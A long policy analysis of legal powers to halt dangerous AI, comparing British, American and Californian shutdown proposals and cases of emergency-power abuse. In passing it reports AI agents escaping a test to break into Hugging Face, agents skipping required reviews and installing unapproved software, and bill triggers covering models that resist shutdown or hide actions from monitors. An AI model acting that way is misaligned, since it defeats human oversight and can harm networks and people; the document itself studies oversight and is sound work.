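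Another objection is that large majorities are easy to get when people are frightened. France's National Assembly approved the first extension in November 2015 by 551 votes to 6, and the one after the Nice attack by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met an 80% threshold. David Cole, an American civil liberties lawyer, criticised Ackerman for relying too much on legislators to protect unpopular minorities, which Cole thought was a job for courts.

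A government could also avoid the rule by putting its emergency powers into an ordinary statute, as France did in 2017 with a simple majority. For AI this might be good, if legislators had time to examine the statute. The rule would be weak in Britain in any case, because Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority.

### A bridge to an ordinary law

A more practical approach is to use a short emergency order until the legislature passes a specific Act, much as the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for Part 2 of the British Act.

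The Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced the bill. Emergency regulations made on the day they introduced it would still have had 24 days to run. Most of the Act's temporary provisions expired after two years, the same length as Case C, and the Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

With an AI Act built the same way, Parliament would hold seven votes, compared with 50 under the Civil Contingencies Act alone. Both Houses would approve one set of emergency regulations (two votes) and then pass the Act (two more, counting only the final vote in each House). The Commons would vote again after 6, 12 and 18 months.

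Parliament acted quickly in 2020 for reasons that might not apply to AI. Officials had already drafted much of the bill for an influenza pandemic, and the main parties agreed that something like it was necessary. A bill to stop frontier training for two years would face determined opposition, and its opponents would only have to delay it until the regulations lapsed. A second set of regulations would give Parliament 60 days in all, which is more realistic. Legislating this fast also limits scrutiny. MPs had one day for all the Commons stages of the Coronavirus Bill, and in the later six-monthly votes they could only keep or reject the temporary provisions as a whole.

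The bridge also has to start from a real emergency. Ministers couldn't use Part 2, even for the first 30 days, just because they thought a two-year pause would be wise. After something like Case A, they could use it to stop the agents and then ask Parliament for a wider law. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar sequence on a global scale in their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, where governments deal with an acute emergency and then set up a lasting regime to monitor and limit computing power.

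Some of that regime could be ready in time. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to setting compute thresholds or controlling chips at the data-centre level, but they consider monitoring built into the chips far from ready. A British Act passed in April could therefore require inspectors in large data centres fairly soon, but it couldn't rely on chips that report their own use.

### What a developer can do in 30 days

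Unless the order said otherwise, a halted developer could continue much of its work. If the order stopped only one large training run, the company could resume it from a saved copy a month later. In the meantime, it could use the same chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, and its researchers could keep improving their methods with help from existing models.

Two companies voluntarily delayed training for short periods in 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI. Lifland's group modeled a six-week delay during which other research continued, and found that dangerous capabilities arrived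 a median of only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. That is 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. At that rate, a 30-day halt would delay dangerous capabilities by about two days.

The estimate depends on a forecasting model that involves a lot of guesswork, and it would be wrong to scale it up to two years, because a developer can work around a short delay but would eventually run out of useful things to do without a large training run. Still, the result suggests that an order's effect depends on what it stops as well as how long it lasts. The same group also modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use each improved model for AI research. It found that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, even though training could continue throughout.

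A 30-day halt that a developer can wait out is therefore a poor way to slow AI down. It can still be useful in Case B, by giving evaluators time to finish their tests or the company time to fix its security. The order should then forbid the company to train saved copies of the model further or use them for research. It should cover every copy because, as Barnett notes, ordinary training leaves many of them on different machines.

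The pause is weakest on day 31, when the regulations expire and the company no longer has a duty not to restart the run. If the tests showed that the model was dangerous, ministers would need new regulations that day to keep the run stopped, and the results would give them a much better case for urgency than they had a month earlier. If the tests were inconclusive, the company could resume training from where it had stopped.

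## How could emergency powers over AI be abused?

A government could abuse emergency powers over AI in four main ways. It could invent or exaggerate an emergency, use a halt order to punish a company it disliked, take over an AI system instead of stopping it, or keep ruling by decree after the danger had passed. South Korea's martial law of 2024 was based on a false emergency, and Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of six years. Neither case was about AI. The closest AI case is the US Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, although the department used procurement law and did not halt any model.

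### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly to stop its members from voting. *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* (Koo) reports that a court later found there had been no war or equivalent emergency. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. That night 190 of the 300 members got into the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. It lasted about six hours.

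In December 2026, an appeal court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol to 23 years in prison for ordering secret drone flights over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that judges in another case found he had told an aide to give foreign journalists a false account of the threat. They also found that he had kept nine ministers out of a legally required cabinet meeting by telling them too late or not at all. The seven-year sentence is now final, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

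Yoon argued that the opposition had crippled the government with impeachments and budget cuts. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, treating these complaints as a motive rather than a lawful purpose. The court held that martial law may not infringe the Assembly's authority, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026).

The case has little to do with AI, but a false AI emergency might be easier to stage. Anyone in Seoul could see that the country was not at war, whereas few people could check a secret claim that a model was about to escape. Officials could also produce an alarming test result by switching off a model's safeguards without disclosing it. Assembly members voted quickly because they knew the emergency was false, but legislators who only suspected that an AI emergency was false might not be sure enough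 to vote against it.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department but did not allow it to use Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use" of the technology, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, citing an urgent national-security interest. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

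Hegseth had used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the one made under a statute that covers only sabotage or subversion of a system by an "adversary". She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

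In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

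Anthropic could still train its models and sell them to other customers, including other parts of the federal government, so this was not a halt. An army can reasonably stop buying a product that won't do what it wants, but Hegseth also labelled the company a security risk and restricted what other firms could buy from it. A halt order could do far more damage to a company that had annoyed the government.

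The "risk" in the Washington ruling consisted of restrictions that Anthropic had added for ethical and safety reasons. If legislators worded an emergency power as broadly as the statute in that case, a government might call a model dangerous for refusing the government's instructions.

### Taking control instead of stopping

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude more freely, not to stop it, and was negotiating as a customer. A government with emergency powers could take a model without negotiating. In Canada and France, officials who wanted to stop the agents in Case A would probably have to requisition the servers, and British emergency regulations also allow requisition. An official who requisitions a server to switch it off also gains possession of any model stored on it.

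Governments have usually requisitioned property in order to use it. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running. An intelligence service might want to use a model that was too dangerous to leave with its developer, particularly if the model was good at breaking into computers.

Taking a model would also be harder to reverse than taking a steel mill. After the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, the companies got their mills back. But officials could copy a model's weights before returning the servers, and the developer might never find out.

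### Hungary's decrees

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government began ruling by decree in March 2020 because of Covid. In May 2022, Orbán declared another emergency over the war in Ukraine. *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Dayanc, 2026) cites local media reports that his government issued more than 170 decrees in connection with the war. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* notes that the emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis.

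Orbán lost an election in April 2026, and the emergency ended on 14 May. His successor, Péter Magyar, had criticised government by decree but asked for a short extension. About 160 decrees were still in force, and Do Rzeczy's *Stan wyjątkowy na Węgrzech. Magyar* explains that letting them all lapse at once could have caused legal chaos. The outgoing government did not extend the emergency, so the new parliament turned decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting, according to Dziennik.pl's *Ważne ogłoszenie Petera Magyara. Węgry kończą z dekretem Viktora Orbana*. Kurir's *MAĐAR UKINUO VANREDNO STANJE KOJE JE UVELA ORBANOVA VLADA!* reports that the surviving measures include fuel price rules and some wider police powers.

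Hungary's emergency had expiry dates, but parliament, where Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, kept extending it. None of the decrees mentioned here concerned AI, but a long halt to AI could create similar problems, because ministers would have to decide which hospitals could keep their models, who could buy chips and which research could continue. After a few years, companies and officials would depend on those decisions, and a new government might be unable to end the emergency quickly.

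### Do emergencies damage democracy?

South Korea and Hungary are well-known cases partly because things went badly there. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) looked for a general pattern in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a democracy with a 2% chance of starting to erode in a normal year would have a 3.5% chance in an emergency.

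They measured erosion with ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that surveys more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The researchers' summary of an earlier version, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), mentions 54 cases of serious decline or breakdown. That version covered the same number of democracies over the same years but estimated a 59% increase, so the result depends noticeably on how they did the analysis.

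Both figures may overstate the effect of emergency powers. They allow for factors such as economic development and inequality, but a coup attempt or a wave of terrorism could lead to an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its harm through a growing security apparatus and populist politics, not through emergency powers. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy is also more likely to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) acknowledges this possibility, calling emergencies a "potential symptom" of a seriously ill democracy. The experts may also rate a country lower simply because its government has declared an emergency.

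The pandemic suggests that the risk of abuse depends heavily on a country's institutions. In spring 2020, 99 governments declared emergencies. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that these declarations did not add to the worldwide decline of democracy that year, though they made existing problems worse in some countries. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, 30 of the 44 states with major violations of democratic standards were autocracies.

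In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) dealt with part of the causation problem by studying natural disasters, which governments don't cause. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the executive could declare an emergency and on how much power it would gain by doing so. They compared these scores with deaths from disasters, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Their model controlled for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government.

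Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more power. In their main model, a country scoring one standard deviation (0.183) higher on executive power would have about 16% more deaths (e^(0.807 × 0.183) = 1.16). They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

Their results don't establish that explanation. They found no significant difference between disasters with and without a declared emergency, which is odd if emergency powers caused the deaths. The model also explains differences between countries much better than changes within one country, so something else about countries with powerful executives may be responsible.

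The power to suspend basic rights was clearly associated with more deaths, but the combined score for seizing property and censoring the media was not. This is mildly reassuring about halt orders, which mainly restrict property and business. Bjørnskov and Voigt still advise limiting governments' emergency powers over property as well as basic rights.

### Three theories of emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about how far law can control a government in an emergency. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive. In their view, every government has to trade some liberty for security, and judges are no better at this than the executive. They also argued that judges act more slowly and know less about the threat. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that elections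 and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

This argument is fairly convincing in Case A, where people might die while a judge listened to experts. It is weaker in Case B because the developer probably knows more about the model than the government does. Public opinion would also be a poor restraint if the government kept its evidence secret.

David Dyzenhaus, a professor at the University of Toronto, argued in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials must be able to justify their actions legally even in an emergency. Legislatures can help by creating special bodies to review urgent or secret decisions. He warned against "grey holes", where some legal limits exist but are too weak to constrain the government. He thought these could be worse than having no limits, because they make arbitrary decisions look lawful.

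The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 looks like a grey hole, because it cited a statute that ruled out most legal challenges and the government kept its evidence secret. Dyzenhaus's approach would require the government to give reasons for a halt order and a tribunal to review it, preferably one with technical staff who could examine secret test results. This would work well in Case B, but a legislature would have to set up the tribunal before it was needed.

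Oren Gross, of the University of Minnesota, worried that governments would stretch ordinary law to fit an emergency and then leave it stretched. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposed that officials who believe they must break the law should do so openly and ask the public or the legislature to approve their actions afterwards. If they don't get approval, they might lose their jobs, face lawsuits or go to prison.

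Under this approach, a minister in Case A would send officers to disconnect the data centre without claiming any legal power to do so. The minister would admit this to Parliament the same day and ask for an Act protecting everyone involved. This could work for one brief action that officials can carry out themselves. It would work badly if they needed the operator's help, because engineers could refuse an order with no legal force, and customers might sue the operator for obeying it. It would be absurd for a two-year pause. The threat of punishment if Parliament refused the Act may not deter much abuse, because frightened legislators might approve almost anything.

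### The cost of having no power

Refusing to create a power to halt AI would not prevent these abuses. A government without a suitable law may stretch another law to cover the case, as the Trump administration did with emergency tariffs and with the June 2026 directive. Laws stretched in this way usually lack the safeguards that legislators would have written into a power to halt AI.

A government that is more careful about the law might fail to act. In Case A, ministers could lose hours while lawyers argued about whether they could requisition a server just to turn it off. Emergency law may also restrain a panicking government. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe Voigt's argument that emergency provisions in a constitution can protect politicians and citizens from the urge "to do something" after a disaster. In this view, emergency measures in ordinary statutes tend to become permanent, while constitutional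 ones offer some assurance that they are temporary.

This is a good argument for having some lawful way to stop AI. A new halt power would help officials who want to follow the law, but it would do much less to stop a government from using other statutes to pressure a company. The Defense Department, for example, already had a normal process for cancelling contracts, and Anthropic complained that the department had avoided it.

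### Which safeguards would help?

| Danger | Safeguards that help most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False or exaggerated emergency | Published reasons, independent tests and a legislative vote within days | Legislators may be unable to check secret technical evidence |
| Order aimed at a disfavoured company | Fast court review and the same criteria for every comparable model | Judges may defer to the government on national security |
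| Taking control of a model | A ban on using, changing or copying it except for safety tests | Secret copies are hard to detect, and the government may use another law |
| Rule by decree after the crisis | A sunset clause, renewal votes and limits on what decrees can cover | A government with a large majority can renew the emergency or make its decrees permanent |

If a government published its reasons, opponents and courts would have a specific claim to check, though the government could still lie, as Yoon's press guidance shows. For a halt order, the government should state which model it tested, who ran the tests and which safeguards were switched off. Officials could leave out details that would help criminals misuse the model, as long as they gave those details to the developer.

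Legislative votes ended martial law in South Korea because the opposition had a majority and the president had no veto over the result. In Hungary, the government's majority made such votes almost useless. Requiring more votes doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, and found that declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, possibly because governments sometimes skip the extra step. Legislators also must be able to meet and communicate, so an order to halt AI should avoid cutting off computers that a parliament, court or election authority depends on.

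Court review is the best protection for a disfavoured company, but only if it is fast. The two judgments on Anthropic's designations came 177 and 206 days after Hegseth's formal decision, which would be too slow for a company under a halt order. A statute could require a hearing within a week and make the government explain why it had stopped one model but not a similar one. The court should also examine the government's motives, as Judge Lin did. The developer's motives matter much less, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer meant well.

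A ban on taking control would need an exception, since evaluators may have to run a model to learn whether it is dangerous. They could test a copy on an isolated computer, record everyone who used it, and return or delete it afterwards. The ban should also stop officials from ordering the developer's engineers to change the model for the government's own purposes. Ministers could write these limits into a requisition order, but they could remove them later, so it would be safer to put them in the statute. Even a statutory ban would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, because the department was using its power as a customer.

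## What would a dedicated AI emergency power look like?

A dedicated AI emergency power would let a minister or official order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system, and would usually require the company to prepare for such an order. British and American politicians proposed several such powers in 2026, but none had become law by the start of December. The most detailed proposals suit an attack that has already begun, as in Case A, and would do very little about the training run in Case B. California's recommendations and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, come closer to covering a danger that has not yet caused harm.

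### Amendment NC12

Alex Sobel, the MP who told the Commons that Britain had no big red button, proposed a shutdown power in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs supported it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

NC12 would allow the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

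The clause calls these "last-resort powers" but doesn't require a minister to show that police or communications law is inadequate. Government lawyers could therefore skip an argument that might take up the first hours of Case A under the Civil Contingencies Act.

Under NC12, regulations "may" confer the power, so a government that disliked the idea could leave the clause unused. If ministers did make the regulations, they would also have to require data centre operators to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for receiving the order, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can't impose duties like these in advance.

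Parliament would have less control than it has under the Civil Contingencies Act. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but neither House would have to vote, and the shutdown would have no expiry date.

The enforcement rules also need work. The clause makes it an offence to breach the preparation and restart duties, but doesn't expressly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself. If an operator seemed to be committing an offence, the minister could send officials to close premises or turn off systems, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. A company that obeyed the shutdown order would have no such right under the clause and have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

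A bigger problem is that NC12 covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. If a developer lost control of an unreleased model during a test and it attacked hospitals, the minister might have no power to act.

### The version in the Lords

The Bill reached the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. By August 2026 Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised clause also covers harm from any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include an unreleased model. However, the minister could still order the shutdown of an individual AI system only if it was widely used. To stop an unreleased one, the minister would have to shut down the data centre, even if other customers depended on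 it.

The Lords version extends the preparation duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale. It also sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaching those duties, compared with three months under emergency regulations. It has a drafting mistake that Parliament could easily correct. The duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the subsection on penalties instead of the one on enforcement powers.

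Kidron also proposed a "red lines" clause. It would require providers of certain AI products to demonstrate that the products could not, for example, evade shutdown, replicate themselves dangerously or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The AI Security Institute would have to approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK. This licensing scheme would apply before a model's release, without anyone declaring an emergency. But it wouldn't stop a company from training the model, and proving that a model can't do something is extremely difficult.

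### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, sets more numerical thresholds than the British clauses. It covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at normal US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year for the bill to apply.

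A literal reading of the revenue test would exclude most new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill might not cover it until January 2028, and the company might have replaced it by then. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires the Secretary to do within 90 days and every year after that.

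The Secretary could issue an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which don't require any deaths or damage, include an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

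The order would have to be proportionate. It might suspend a few accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from processing requests, or shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital that used the model could then keep operating.

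The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary.

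A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The same court ruled on Anthropic 206 days after the Defense Department's decision. The bill also sets no time limit for orders and has no rules on when a company may restart.

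The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would take in more than $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to stop it. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

### California and the FRONTIER Act

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations prepared with help from four outside experts. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent tests throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

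Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI system. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

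CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would use the power when companies refused to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut them down, and report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

UA.News points out that the recommendations have no legal force and that the state cannot yet use this framework to shut down models. California's general emergency law probably already allows the governor to stop the attack in Case A, but only within the area the proclamation covers. A new statute could apply to a company's conduct more generally, which would help if a San Francisco developer ran its model in Texas. The company could still argue that California was burdening interstate trade too heavily.

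California's legislature could consider new bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, which could block part of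 California's plan. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but a week later the sponsors had not published the new text.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lieu will be part of the House leadership. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. She also describes AI as one of the few subjects with bipartisan support, so a veto isn't certain.

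The table compares the two British texts, the Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations.

| | NC12 | Lords version | Kill Switch Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A widely available AI system compromises a network and poses a catastrophic risk | The same, but for any AI system running in a data centre | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of control |
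| Order | Shut down a data centre or a widely available AI system | The same | Any proportionate step, up to full shutdown | Least restrictive step that removes the threat |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the intelligence director | State officials |
| Time limit | None | None | None | Until the imminent danger has passed |
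| Review | Report to Parliament within 7 days; High Court for enforcement action | The same, once corrected | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Court can suspend the order |
| Preparation | Equipment, secure channels and drills for data centres | The same, and for large AI providers | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Proof of ability to shut down; incident reports within 48 hours |
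| Restarting | After an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat | The same, and for large AI providers | No rules | When officials lift the order; an investigation follows |

The rules on restarting are the least developed part. NC12 doesn't make clear who would decide that an operator had done enough to prevent a repeat, so an honest operator could wait for weeks without knowing what else to fix. Under California's approach, officials might instead have to lift an order too early, when an attack had stopped but before they had found out why it started.

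### Why the British government refused

The British government rejected the Lords proposal in autumn 2026 because developers abroad could still build dangerous models and make them available. That is a poor argument against a power mainly about data centres in Britain. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, argued that the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on threats within its borders (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar point in October, saying that if the state cannot exercise "meaningful control" over technologies the country depends on, the public can't either (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

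The government wants an international agreement to cover models abroad. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the Prime Minister plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek one that would let people intervene when AI systems go wrong. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had supported NC12, welcomed this. Countries would still need national laws to put an agreement into effect, and it would be awkward for Britain to ask other governments to adopt a power it had refused to create.

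### What the government proposed instead

The government's own amendment of 19 October only lets it gather information after an incident. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry. Smith notes that the clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, but which incidents it would cover seems uncertain. According to Miller, when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example in the Commons, he replied that he might have to write to her.

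A different set of government amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), comes closer to a halt power. These amendments would let ministers order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a product from a supplier in any country if the product might threaten national security. In an urgent case, ministers could immediately add a provider to the list of organisations they can direct. The addition would lapse unless both Houses approved it within 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks of more than four days.

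With this power, a minister could make hospitals and banks stop using an unsafe AI model within hours, even if its developer was in California. It would be much less useful in Case A, because the hospitals don't use the agents that are attacking them. The minister could also keep the reasons for a direction secret on national-security grounds and forbid the provider to disclose the direction. A company whose model was removed from British hospitals this way might learn as little as Anthropic says it did from the US directive in June.

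MPs debated the Bill again in late November, after the Lords added the provision on AI agents. The Bill was still not law at the start of December, and ministers had not accepted a general power to shut down AI.

### Cases A, B and C under the new powers

In Case A, the Lords version of NC12 would probably work better than the Civil Contingencies Act if the data centre was in Britain. The Slough operator would already have a secure line to the government and would have practised a shutdown. The minister would not need to appoint a regional coordinator or renew the order after 30 days. The original NC12 would work just as well if the agents used a popular commercial model, but might fail if they used an unreleased one. Neither text would help investigators find the right data centre or let the government shut down one in Virginia.

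The Kill Switch Act would close a large gap in American law, because the president currently has no clear emergency power over a domestic AI company. If attackers were using a commercial model through the developer's own service, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend their accounts. The bill would help little if the attackers had downloaded a model and were running it on rented servers, because the developer would have nothing to switch off and the data centre's owner would probably not meet the revenue test. The British clauses are stronger here because they cover buildings as well as models.

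It is also unclear whether the Kill Switch Act covers an attack that a human ordered. Its loss-of-control trigger requires a goal that the "developer or operator" did not intend. If the criminal counts as the operator, the attack would not meet that requirement. The Secretary might then have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, unless the agents had hidden their actions or resisted a shutdown.

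The attack that prompted the bill might not have met the bill's conditions either. Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of an unreleased model, and that the bill excludes both structured testing and systems that outsiders can't use. The government could argue that the exclusion for testing stopped applying when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument is reasonable, but it wouldn't satisfy the requirement that the company offer the system to others.

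Case B would fall outside both NC12 and the Kill Switch Act, because the British clauses require a network to have been compromised and the American bill requires an incident to have occurred. Miotti said NC12 would also help if someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. There is little support for this in the text, whose only provision specifically about superintelligence requires ministers to report on the danger every six months. The Lords version might apply if the unfinished model had broken out of its test environment and tampered with the data centre's own systems.

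California's trigger fits Case B much better. As UA.News describes it, a catastrophic threat must be imminent, but a loss of control only has to be a serious risk, which is what the evaluators warn of in Case B. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers the development of AI, but a company would argue that a danger some months away is not "imminent". Under both proposals, officials would still have to show that the evaluators were right, though California's independent tests during training would give them more evidence.

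None of these powers would support the two-year pause in Case C. An order under NC12 has no expiry date, so it could keep one data centre closed for two years, but the minister would need a separate emergency for each company. California's recommendations include a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Such a limit could last for years but would not restrict ordinary training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September by announcing a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill's definition, as quoted by WLRN, includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", which could lead to years of argument about whether existing models already qualify.

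### What a legal power can't supply

Perez's *The Law of Stop* gives some idea of how much these proposals could achieve. Perez argues that someone who wants to stop an AI system needs not only legal authority but also the technical means, an institution that is ready to act, and enough standing for others to accept their judgment of the danger.

Perez found binding requirements on stopping in seven instruments, and NC12 and the Kill Switch Act would each add to that number. Both address the technical side of stopping as well as the legal side, which matters because in Perez's data, incidents involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical element. Neither proposal gives much guidance on whose judgment should count when the developer's experts disagree with the government's.

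Perez's figures on incidents warrant caution. The two language models that coded the reports may have made the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training. Reported incidents are also a poor sample of all incidents, because companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. Many of the incidents in which nobody stopped the AI system may have been over before anyone noticed, so a shutdown power would not have changed them. The survey of 40 instruments is also limited, because counting legal requirements doesn't show whether anybody could carry them out.

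### Objections to a shutdown power

Critics can fairly object that the triggers are vague. NC12 does not define "large-scale disruption", so ministers would have a lot of discretion. The Kill Switch Act sets figures for some triggers, but others are so broad that they could cover trivial misbehaviour. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found its AI agents skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. If a large developer's model did the same while working for a customer, the Secretary might be able to call it a loss-of-control scenario.

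The sponsors could answer that the order must be proportionate, so a skipped review could justify only a minor measure. But a government that wanted to pressure a company could find minor incidents almost any week. It would be safer to require serious harm, or a high likelihood of it, for every trigger.

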